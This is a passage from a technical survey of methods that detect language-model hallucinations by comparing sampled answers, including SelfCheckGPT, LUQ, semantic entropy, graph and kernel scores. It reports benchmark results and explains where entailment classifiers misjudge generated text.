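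LUQ-Pair's runs are also shorter than LUQ's, so the amount of computation grows less than the number of runs. One LUQ run processes a sentence and a whole answer, or M + 1 sentences. LUQ-Pair replaces it with M runs of two sentences each, or 2M sentences in total. For an answer of eight sentences, LUQ-Pair makes eight times as many runs but processes 16 sentences instead of 9, which is less than twice as much text. On hardware that handles many short inputs at once, the difference in time could be small.

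### The original tests of SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They avoided very obscure subjects by choosing ones with long Wikipedia articles. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as majorly inaccurate, 33.1% as having minor inaccuracies and 27.0% as accurate. The table shows the AUC-PR for three tasks. The prompted version replaces the classifier with ChatGPT, which is asked whether a sample supports the sentence and answers yes or no.

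| Method | Any inaccurate sentence | Major errors in partly accurate passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 |

The NLI classifier nearly matches ChatGPT in the first column, and Manakul and colleagues suggest that it may be the most practical choice because it needs much less computation. In the middle column, which leaves out 32 entirely fabricated passages and tests whether a method can find the major errors in the rest, the classifier is 8 points behind ChatGPT and slightly behind BERTScore. BERTScore compares the words of two sentences using a neural network's representations of them, without judging entailment. Sentence scores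 are meant to separate the bad sentences from the good ones within a passage. The middle column requires this, whereas a method can do well in the first column just by detecting that GPT-3 has no information about a person.

Another of their experiments suggests that the classifier itself is part of the problem. They replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, a far more reliable source. On the harder task, ChatGPT's AUC-PR rose by 12 points to 65.26, but the NLI classifier's rose by only 3, to 48.14. Some remaining errors concern details that the paragraph doesn't mention, but this limits ChatGPT and the classifier equally.

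### The original tests of LUQ

Zhang and colleagues asked six language models for biographies of 500 people. They measured factuality with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. Three annotators also rated 50 of the biographies, and their ratings correlated with FActScore's at 0.88. The table shows the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and factuality. A more negative correlation is better.

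| Model | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.531 | −0.604 | −0.613 | −0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.651 | −0.713 | −0.728 | −0.756 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.668 | −0.718 | −0.729 | −0.757 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.703 | −0.738 | −0.761 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.756 | −0.776 | −0.805 | −0.836 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.845 | −0.851 | −0.861 | −0.872 |

LUQ beats SelfCheckGPT-NLI for every model, by 0.006 to 0.073, though SelfCheckGPT-NLI has the better Spearman correlation for Tulu and Gemini. Zhang and colleagues measured factuality only for the first answer, so scoring the other answers as well helps LUQ predict the accuracy of the first. This is probably because the first answer's accuracy depends largely on how much information the model has about the person, and averaging over many answers measures that with less noise. But LUQ needs N + 1 times as many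 classifier runs.

LUQ-Pair improves on LUQ by 0.009 to 0.029, and LUQ-Atomic improves on LUQ by 0.021 to 0.060. Zhang and colleagues point out that the comparison may favour LUQ-Atomic, because FActScore also uses ChatGPT to split texts into facts. They recommend plain LUQ when speed matters, LUQ-Atomic when accuracy matters more, and LUQ-Pair when there is no budget for calls to a language model.

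The correlation is weakest for GPT-4, which declined to answer 13% of the questions, including about 30% of those about the least-known people. These refusals removed many cases where its answers would have been both inaccurate and inconsistent. The remaining biographies were mostly accurate, and a strong correlation is harder to get when accuracy varies less.

These correlations were calculated across biographies of different people. Both factuality and agreement were higher for well-known people, so a score could correlate well with factuality without identifying any false sentences. Such a score can still help decide which questions to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the 15% of questions with the highest LUQ scores, average factuality rose by 5 to 7 percentage points for each of the five models. Each model needs its own threshold, because average uncertainty ranged from 0.21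 for GPT-4 to 0.62 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Samples that are nearly identical provide little information, so temperature matters. Zhang and colleagues varied it for GPT-3.5, Yi and Vicuna. LUQ's correlation with factuality grew stronger as the temperature rose, then levelled off and in some cases weakened. They suggest that very diverse samples leave too many sentences without support, including true ones. Their main experiments used a temperature of 0.7.

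More samples helped both LUQ and SelfCheckGPT, but with diminishing returns. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples when they compared sentences or claims with whole samples. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUC-PR of 54 with both 5 and 20 samples, but using 20 samples increased the time from 8.4 to 14.1 seconds.

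These results are averages over many sentences, and the score of any one sentence is still noisy with five samples. If each sample supports a sentence either fully or not at all, and the true rate of support is one half, the standard error of the sentence's average score is 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty. Five samples may be enough to rank a large set of claims, but they are a weak basis for rejecting any one of them.

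### Counting the samples that support a claim

A simpler approach is to count supporting samples instead of averaging probabilities. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares two ways to do this. Both split an answer into atomic claims and have a judge compare each claim with every sample. The first divides the number of supporting samples by the total number of samples. The second separates samples that conflict with the claim from samples that do not mention it, and leaves the latter out:

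confidence = supporting / (supporting + conflicting)

Suppose two of ten samples support a claim and the other eight do not mention it. The first formula gives 0.2 and the second gives 1. If no sample mentions the claim, the first gives 0 and the second is undefined, because it divides zero by zero.

Leaving out the silent samples greatly weakened the score, even though failing to mention a fact is not the same as denying it. On biographies by three small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B), the first formula had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, while the second, which omits silent samples, had 0.64 to 0.66. The gap was also between 0.17 and 0.19 on two broader sets of questions. Silence is therefore useful evidence that a claim is wrong, which counts against the argument that neutral pairs do not matter for factuality. The first formula used Llama 3 8B as its judge, so the absolute numbers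 may not carry over to a small NLI classifier.

Two-way normalisation matches neither formula, because it ignores the neutral logit but keeps the silent samples in the average.

Counting silence as a lack of support also gives low confidence to true details that few samples mention. *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 who founded Apple and extracted short "concepts" from four sampled answers. All four named Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne, and that concept had an uncertainty of almost zero. Only one mentioned that Wayne soon sold his stake, which is true but had the highest uncertainty of all the concepts, 7.97.

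Vague claims have the opposite problem. *Atomic Calibration* found that confidence based on agreement between samples was lowest in the middle of long answers. Its explanation is that openings and endings contain general statements that appear in many samples, such as that someone "made a significant impact in his field", while the middle covers specific events that vary between samples. A model could therefore raise its scores by writing less informative answers.

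Unlike the other methods, CLUE pools the concepts from all the samples, so it scores even ideas that the main answer left out. It also averages the negative logarithm of the support score rather than the score itself, which gives very low scores much more weight. If nine samples support a concept at 0.99 and one at 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.89, but the average negative logarithm is 0.93, which is equivalent to a support score of only 0.39. If the low score were 0.1 instead, the equivalent support score would be 0.79. The difference between 0.0001 and 0.1 should hardly matter, because both clearly mean that the sample does not support the concept.

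Wang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88 on three question sets, using labels from a classifier rather than from people. The classifier labelled a concept as hallucinated if the reference answer did not support it. They used the same classifier to compute the uncertainty, so if it makes the same mistake in both places, the mistake counts as a success. They also excluded concepts with intermediate scores, which are the hardest to classify.

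They did use human judgements in another test. Crowdworkers saw a question with either two concepts or two full sentences, and chose the more relevant one. The concept with lower uncertainty matched the majority's choice 91% of the time, while SelfCheckGPT-NLI's scores for the sentences matched it 58% of the time. This gap is weak evidence against sentence scores. Two full answers to "Who is the founder of Apple?" are both relevant, so often neither is clearly the better choice, and neither task asked the workers whether anything was true.

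### Results on newer models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison for short answers. It covers two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three sets of questions, with five samples per question. Of the 11 methods that compare samples, SelfCheckGPT-NLI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.783, but the next three were within 0.003.

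All four ways of asking the model how confident it is beat SelfCheckGPT-NLI when sampled five times, but did worse than it when sampled once. In the best version, the model lists candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". Its average AUROC was 0.771 with one sample and 0.825 with five samples combined. An NLI classifier is therefore no longer the best way to use five samples on short factual questions. Wang and Zhang did not test LUQ, which would have few sentences to compare in answers this short.

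On TriviaQA, one of the three sets, SelfCheckGPT-NLI did worse with stronger models. Its AUROC was about 0.84 for the two Qwen3 models, one of which answered roughly half of the questions correctly and the other roughly three quarters. It was 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which got almost 90% right. One explanation is that a strong model's few errors are often misconceptions that it repeats in every sample. AUROC did not drop in this way on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts and all four models still made many mistakes.

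Bouchard and colleagues tested long answers from Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4. They scored only the main answer, so the scorer they call LUQ could equally be called SelfCheckGPT-NLI. The table shows correlations between confidence and factuality for biographies, where higher is better. The first three columns are LUQ, LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic, which use the two-way score. The fourth uses the three-way p_e, and the last compares whole answers using BERTScore.

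| Model | Sentences | Best-matching sentence | Claims | Claims, p_e | Whole answers, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Splitting answers into claims still helped for all five models, but LUQ-Pair lost its advantage, because matching single sentences gave a lower correlation every time. Arbitrary scores for neutral pairs can't fully explain this, since matching also did worse with p_e, which stays near zero for those pairs. Missing context in the single-sentence premises may contribute. Bouchard and colleagues also used an older version of DeBERTa than Zhang and colleagues did.

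BERTScore on whole answers beat the sentence scores for all five models, so scoring sentences with two-way normalisation is hard to justify if the only goal is to rank whole biographies. Scoring claims with p_e gave the best results in the table, but for the two GPT models it was only 0.01 ahead of BERTScore, which doesn't need a language model to extract the claims. However, BERTScore on whole answers cannot show which claim is doubtful.

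More elaborate ways of combining claim scores have added little so far. One family of methods builds a graph linking each claim to the samples that entail it, and gives more confidence to claims near the centre. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, averaging a claim's entailment probabilities over the samples came within 0.01 AUROC of the best method in all ten combinations of model and question set. The graph methods also have to extract and merge the claims from every sample, which left about three times as many claims to compare. *SeSE* (2025) uses the same kind of graph to measure how firmly each claim belongs to the graph's densely connected core. *IUQ* (2026) also takes the order of the claims into account, so an inconsistent claim raises the uncertainty of later claims, with less effect on those further away.

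A system can also use claim scores to edit an answer, by deleting the least supported claims and having a language model rewrite the text from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. However, the edited biographies were much shorter, and some of the deleted claims were true.

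## Grouping whole answers by meaning

A short answer usually makes only one claim, so splitting it into sentences helps little. Semantic entropy instead groups whole answers by meaning and measures how they are spread across the groups.

### Building the groups

Kuhn and colleagues build the groups one answer at a time:

1. The first answer starts a group.
2. For each later answer, software takes the first member of an existing group and puts the question in front of both answers. The NLI classifier then judges the pair in both directions.
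3. If "entailment" is the most probable label both times, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise the software tries the next group.
4. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

This is the bidirectional entailment test. "Paris, on the Seine" and "Paris" should fail it, because the second does not entail the first.

Comparing each answer with only one member of each group saves work. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons instead of 45, though ten that all differ still need 45.

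### From groups to entropy

Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is the probability that an answer falls in the group. In Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example, the two Paris answers form a group with a probability of 0.9, and "London" has a probability of 0.1. The semantic entropy is therefore 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33, compared with an entropy of 0.94 without grouping.

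Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers estimate the group probabilities from sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divide by the total for all groups. The division matters because they first adjust each answer's probability for its length, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the adjusted values can add up to more than 1. For example, two answers with means of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7.

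Their discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples. If eight of ten samples name Portugal, one names Spain and one names Italy, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot.

Other papers use the same name for different estimates. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) weights each group by its share of the samples but takes the logarithm of the group's summed token probability. Kuhn and colleagues' original approximation gives every group equal weight. The table applies all four estimates to the Paris example, assuming that three of four samples fall in the Paris group.

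| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, continuous | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, discrete | −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 | 0.56 |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | −0.75 ln 0.9 − 0.25 ln 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Kuhn and colleagues, as printed | −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 | 1.20 |

The second and third estimates approach 0.33 as the number of samples grows, but the last does not, because it averages over groups and so gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as unbiased, which would be true if it averaged over samples.

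Even a sound estimate tends to be too low with few samples, because rare meanings may not appear. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) treats this like an ecologist's problem of estimating how many species a survey missed. A standard formula estimates the share of meanings already seen as 1 − f/n, where n is the number of samples and f is the number of groups with a single member. In the Portugal example this is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, so the three observed groups suggest 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 meanings in all. This total can't be calculated when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated share is then zero.

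McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with a graph score, described below, and used the result to correct the discrete entropy. They treated the continuous entropy from 100 samples as the true value. On biomedical questions answered by Gemma 3 12B, the correction cut the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate from 1.79 to 0.69. The continuous entropy, which uses token probabilities, was also too low when computed from few samples.

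### When two answers count as the same

The entropy also depends on the rule for merging answers, which can differ even between papers that claim to follow the same algorithm. Lin and colleagues say they follow Kuhn and colleagues, but they merge two answers whenever entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even if neutral is the most probable label. This is the same as requiring a two-way score above 0.5 in each direction, so it has the same problem with neutral pairs.

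Suppose the classifier compares two of the answers about the plague of Athens, "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle", and in both directions its logits are −1 for entailment, 5 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. Neutral is by far the most probable label, but Lin and colleagues' rule puts these unrelated answers in the same group because entailment scores slightly higher than contradiction.

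Farquhar and colleagues use a third rule for biographies, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They loosened the test because DeBERTa missed slightly more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The table shows how the three rules treat different pairs of labels.

| Labels in the two directions | Kuhn and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | Lin and colleagues |
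|---|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | merge | merge | merge |
| entailment, neutral | separate | merge | merge if entailment beats contradiction in the neutral direction |
| neutral, neutral | separate | separate | merge if entailment beats contradiction both ways |
| entailment, contradiction | separate | separate | separate |

Whether to merge the answers in the second row is a matter of judgement. The strict rule separates an exact date from the year alone, which is unhelpful if the question only asks for the year. The looser rule for biographies would merge "a cancer drug" with "a drug for lung cancer", which is unhelpful if the question asks which cancer the drug treats. In the third row, neither answer supports the other, so there is no good reason to merge them.

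### Why the order of the answers can matter

If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Comparing a new answer with just one member of each group relies on this property, called transitivity. A classifier's judgements are not always transitive, because the classifier makes errors and sometimes labels answers as equivalent when they are only nearly so.

Lin and colleagues discuss the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Suppose three sampled answers are "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Greece", and the classifier matches "Olympia, Greece" with each of the others but does not match "Olympia" with "Greece". If "Olympia, Greece" comes first, both other answers join it, leaving one group and an entropy of zero. If either of the others comes first, the same three answers form two groups and the discrete entropy is 0.64.

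Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order of the samples, but say they inspected the outputs and found no noticeable problem. Users can check this for their own data by shuffling the samples and recomputing the score, which requires no new answers from the language model.

One way to remove the dependence is to compare every pair of answers and group any that are connected by a chain of matches. *VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025) both do this for models that answer questions about images. In the Zeus example, this always produces one group, which includes both "Olympia" and "Greece" even though the classifier did not match them. With more samples, a few mistaken matches could link many different answers. *HEDGE* adds a filter that blocks merges between contradictory answers.

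*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) still adds texts one at a time, but a text joins a group if it matches any member, not just the first. A second algorithm later breaks up large groups. The order of the texts can still affect the first stage. If "Olympia" and "Greece" come first, they start separate groups, and "Olympia, Greece" then joins only one of them.

### Measuring similarity without groups

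Lin and colleagues also propose scores that avoid the yes-or-no decision. They treat the answers as points in a network and weight the link between each pair by the average of its two entailment probabilities. Suppose the answers to the Zeus question are "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth", with the invented weights below. An answer's degree is the sum of the weights on its links, plus 1 for its similarity to itself.

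| | Olympia | Olympia, full sentence | Corinth | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Olympia, full sentence | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Corinth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The simplest score uses the degrees. Dividing each answer's degree by the number of answers gives a confidence of 0.63 for both Olympia answers and 0.40 for "Corinth". The question's uncertainty is one minus the average confidence, or 0.44.

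The eigenvalue score estimates the number of meanings. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix L computed from the weights w and the degrees d:

L(i, j) = I(i, j) − w(i, j) / √(d(i) × d(j))

I(i, j) is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. A matrix's eigenvalues are numbers that summarise its structure, and for this matrix, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. With graded weights, the groups are rarely completely separate, so Lin and colleagues also count eigenvalues close to zero, each for a little less than one. The score is the sum of 1 − λ over every eigenvalue λ below 1. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0.22 and 0.89, so the score is 1 + 0.78 + 0.11 = 1.89, or roughly two meanings.

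The eigenvalue score changes gradually as the classifier becomes less sure. Suppose the similarity of the two Olympia answers falls from 0.8 to 0.45 because neutral becomes the top label in one direction. Kuhn and colleagues' rule then splits them, and the discrete entropy jumps from 0.64 to 1.10, its maximum for three answers. The eigenvalue score rises only from 1.89 to 2.12.

Eccentricity, the third score, uses the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per answer, and an answer's k numbers are its coordinates. An answer far from the average position gets low confidence. With k = 2, the distances are 0.41 for each Olympia answer and 0.82 for "Corinth". The question's uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.00.

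A weakness of eccentricity is that it can stay the same when answers become less similar. In this example, lowering the similarity of the Olympia answers from 0.8 to 0.45 leaves all three distances unchanged, because every eigenvector has length 1, whatever its eigenvalue. The uncertainty score therefore depends heavily on how many eigenvectors it includes.

Lin and colleagues tested the scores by refusing to answer more and more of the most uncertain questions and averaging the accuracy on those that remained. For LLaMA on the TriviaQA question set, the average was 85.0% with the eigenvalue score, 79.2% with semantic entropy and 61.2% with random refusals. The eigenvalue score beat semantic entropy in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set that allowed the comparison. Which of the three graph scores they used mattered less than which similarity measure they used.

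The comparison was probably unfair to semantic entropy, which used groups built with the loose merge rule. On questions about a supplied passage, counting these groups gave GPT-3.5 an average accuracy of 80.7%, barely above the 79.8% from random refusals. We would expect this if the rule put most answers in the same group.

### Kernel and density methods

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, also starts from a graph of NLI judgements. As *SENECA* (2026) describes it, the method applies a kernel to the graph's Laplacian, L, and computes the von Neumann entropy of the resulting matrix. A common choice is the heat kernel, exp(−tL), which spreads similarity along the links, so two answers can count as more similar because both resemble a third. The parameter t controls how far similarity spreads.

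Von Neumann entropy applies the usual −p ln p formula to a matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to add up to 1. It can be seen as an extension of discrete semantic entropy. The ten samples that name Portugal, Spain and Italy give a ten-by-ten matrix, with 0.1 wherever two answers share a meaning and zero elsewhere. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.64, the same as the discrete semantic entropy. A kernel replaces the zeros and the 0.1s with graded values.

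*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) changes three parts of this approach. It combines NLI scores with the similarity of sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's overall meaning), lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and replaces von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order. At order 2, Rényi entropy is the negative logarithm of the sum of squared eigenvalues. This gives 0.42 for the Portugal example instead of 0.64 because the two stray answers count for less.

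Their method had the best or second-best AUROC in most combinations of four small models and four question sets. But they chose order 2 after comparing six values on those same question sets, which may make the result look better than it is. They cite the order problem as a reason for using partial membership, but never test it directly. Their "hard" alternative assigns each answer to its strongest group, so it doesn't depend on the order either.

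In *Semantic Density*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) score each answer instead of each question. They treat answers as points in a space where equivalent answers coincide, contradictory ones lie in opposite directions and unrelated ones lie at right angles. With suitable scaling, the squared distances are 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively, so the expected squared distance is p_c + p_n/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the similarity, p_e + p_n/2, which is the formula that gives neutral half credit. An answer's semantic density is its average similarity to the sampled answers, weighted by their probabilities. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, "Paris" gets 0.9 and "London" gets 0.1 if London contradicts both Paris answers.

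Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy's AUROC was only 0.545 to 0.690, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Qiu and Miikkulainen scored each distinct answer to a question, whereas semantic entropy gives all of them the same score. They also generated the answers by searching for varied, probable texts, whereas semantic entropy assumes random samples.

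Lin and colleagues' degree score is a fairer comparison for semantic density because it also scores each answer. On Natural Questions, it was within 0.01 of semantic density for six of the seven models and beat it for the seventh, without using token probabilities. Semantic density led more clearly on the other question sets, typically by 0.03 to 0.06.

### How well the scores predict mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 400 questions from each of five sets, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They measured uncertainty from answers sampled at temperature 1, and used GPT-4 to judge whether a separate answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, was correct. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its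 own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the continuous one.

These results are weaker evidence for off-the-shelf NLI models than they seem, because GPT-3.5 made the entailment judgements. Kuhn and colleagues did use DeBERTa, and their improvement over length-normalised entropy was much smaller. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.828 on TriviaQA and from 0.753 to 0.767 on questions about a supplied passage. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences. A model can word these in many more ways than a short phrase, so plain entropy included more irrelevant variation.

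Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa for biographies, where it predicted errors better than the alternatives on their training data. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from them, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This method beat asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the alternative answers. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, with only 21 biographies.

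More recent results with off-the-shelf classifiers are much worse. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested six models on text and image questions, in 18 combinations of model and question set, drawing 20 samples per question. The table shows AUROCs for the three text sets, each averaged over three models, and for all 18 combinations. Token entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over a single answer.

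| Score | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.674 | 0.577 | 0.488 | 0.610 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.612 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.555 | 0.677 |
| Token entropy | 0.738 | 0.669 | 0.589 | 0.640 |

Semantic entropy was slightly worse than guessing on WebQuestions and, on average, worse than token entropy, which needs no extra samples. Kernel language entropy did better with the same kind of classifier, probably because one doubtful judgement changes a weight slightly instead of splitting a group.

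When Hoche and colleagues replaced the classifier with a comparison model trained for this purpose, semantic entropy rose to 0.726 and kernel language entropy to 0.756, narrowing the gap between them from 0.067 to 0.030. Grading the similarities therefore seems to help most when the comparisons are unreliable, and improving the comparisons helps more than either change to the formula.

McCabe and colleagues also found that graded scores beat semantic entropy. They ranked ten methods by head-to-head AUROC on four question sets, using five models with up to 12 billion parameters. The eigenvalue score, kernel language entropy and the paper's own corrected count of meanings were in contention for first place, and all three ranked above both versions of semantic entropy.

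Grouping often needs far fewer comparisons than graded scores, which require the classifier to compare every pair of answers. Groups are also easier to inspect. A user can read the answers in each group and see whether the classifier has put two wordings of the same answer in different groups. This mistake is much harder to spot in a list of eigenvalues.

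## Where entailment models misjudge ordinary generated text

Semantic entropy and the graph scores depend on the classifier's judgements of which answers mean the same thing. Those judgements are mostly right for short factual answers, but they become less accurate when some answers are fragments, when one answer includes more detail than another, or when answers are long, even if every word is familiar.

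### Checks against human labels

Kuhn and colleagues tested bidirectional entailment against hand labels for 300 samples from each of two question sets. It matched the labels for 92.7% of the samples on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, where the questions are about a supplied passage.

These figures depend on how many pairs really match. Kuhn and colleagues' largest model gave ten answers to each question. On CoQA, those answers formed an average of only 1.27 groups when the model got the question right and 1.77 when it got it wrong. Most pairs therefore matched, and a test that labeled every pair equivalent might also have scored well. Kuhn and colleagues do not say how many errors were false merges (treating two meanings as one) and how many were false splits (treating one meaning as two).

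At a sampling temperature of 1.5, the entailment model's accuracy fell to 61% on 100 labelled judgements. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and even people find it hard to say whether two such answers mean the same thing. At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalised entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, predicted mistakes better than semantic entropy.

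In a more recent check, most of the errors were false splits. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used a larger DeBERTa to group ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 100 questions. A language model assessed the groups, people reviewed its assessments, and the accuracy was 94%. Most of the errors involved refusals. When Llama said in several ways that it did not know, DeBERTa put the refusals in separate groups.

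McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with several correct answers, such as one asking for a piece of music by Beethoven, and kept 131 of them. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. The classifier agreed with this person on 85% of answer pairs when a question's answers had more than one meaning, and on 89% when they all had the same meaning. Every disagreement in the second case is a false split, so the classifier wrongly separated about 11% of those pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% when used as the judge instead, but it did better than the classifier on another measure of how well the groups matched the person's, so neither judge was clearly better.

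### Fragments and question prefixes

MultiNLI consists mostly of complete sentences, but language models often answer with only a name or a date. Hoche and colleagues paired each of 1,000 correct full-sentence answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with its bare reference answer, such as "Paris". The pairs' average NLI similarity was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Putting the question before each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues do, supplies the missing context. But a question followed by a one-word answer is also unlike the training data, and the exact format can matter. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies when to pass a question to another model, describes a bug in its software, which wrapped each answer in a template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". The template lowered the entailment probabilities so much that even nearly identical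 answers looked different, and the developers turned it off by default.

McCabe and colleagues also left the question out when they obtained the agreement figures above. No format clearly works best for every classifier. A user can catch the worst problems by running a few nearly identical answers through the whole pipeline and checking that the entailment probabilities are close to 1.

### Harmless extra detail

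Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One of the sampled answers they print gives 1998, and two give 1 October 1998. These answers are consistent, but the software put them in different groups. Semantic entropy was high enough to flag the answer as a probable error, while ordinary entropy, computed from token probabilities, was not.

GPT-3.5's judgement was reasonable, since the full date entails the year but not the reverse, so a better classifier would not have fixed this. Under the two-way rule, any detail that appears in only one answer separates the pair. Farquhar and colleagues say that the distinction probably did not matter for this question but would matter for others. For example, someone asking about a filing deadline needs to know the day as well as the year.

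Semantic entropy does not distinguish optional details from disagreements. If half the samples give only the year and half give the full date, the discrete entropy is 0.69, the same as if half named Portugal and half named Spain. More optional details make this worse. If a model always gives the right answer and independently includes each of three further details half the time, there are eight equally likely versions of the answer. Two samples match only if they include the same details, which happens one time in eight.

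*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes an extreme case in which a model was asked for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly answered Canberra but added different details, including a wrong region, an invented history and made-up statistics. The normalised entropy reached its maximum of 1.0, although almost all the samples agreed on the capital. This high score is a mistake if the user only wants the capital, but less clearly so if the user will read the whole answer, because the added details were unreliable.

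The developers responded by extracting a short answer from each sample and comparing those answers instead. This removes the extra detail but produces the kind of fragments that NLI classifiers handle badly. Extraction is safest when every answer has the same form, so that the classifier compares "Canberra" with "Canberra" and not with a full sentence.

Classifiers also make mistakes that the entailment rule does not explain when two answers differ in detail. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was 0.29. If this figure averages the two directions, a pair in which only the longer answer entails the shorter one should score about 0.5. A score of 0.29 would then mean that the classifier often failed to detect even that entailment.

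Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three examples that failed the bidirectional test with DeBERTa-large:

| First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|
| The mitochondria produce energy for the cells. | Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body. |
| Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water. | When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling. |
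| Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur. | All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair. |

Most readers would accept the two sentences in each pair as the same answer. The third pair does fail under strict logic, since having "hair or fur" does not entail having hair. The first pair's failure is harder to defend, because "in the body" adds almost nothing to a sentence about cells.

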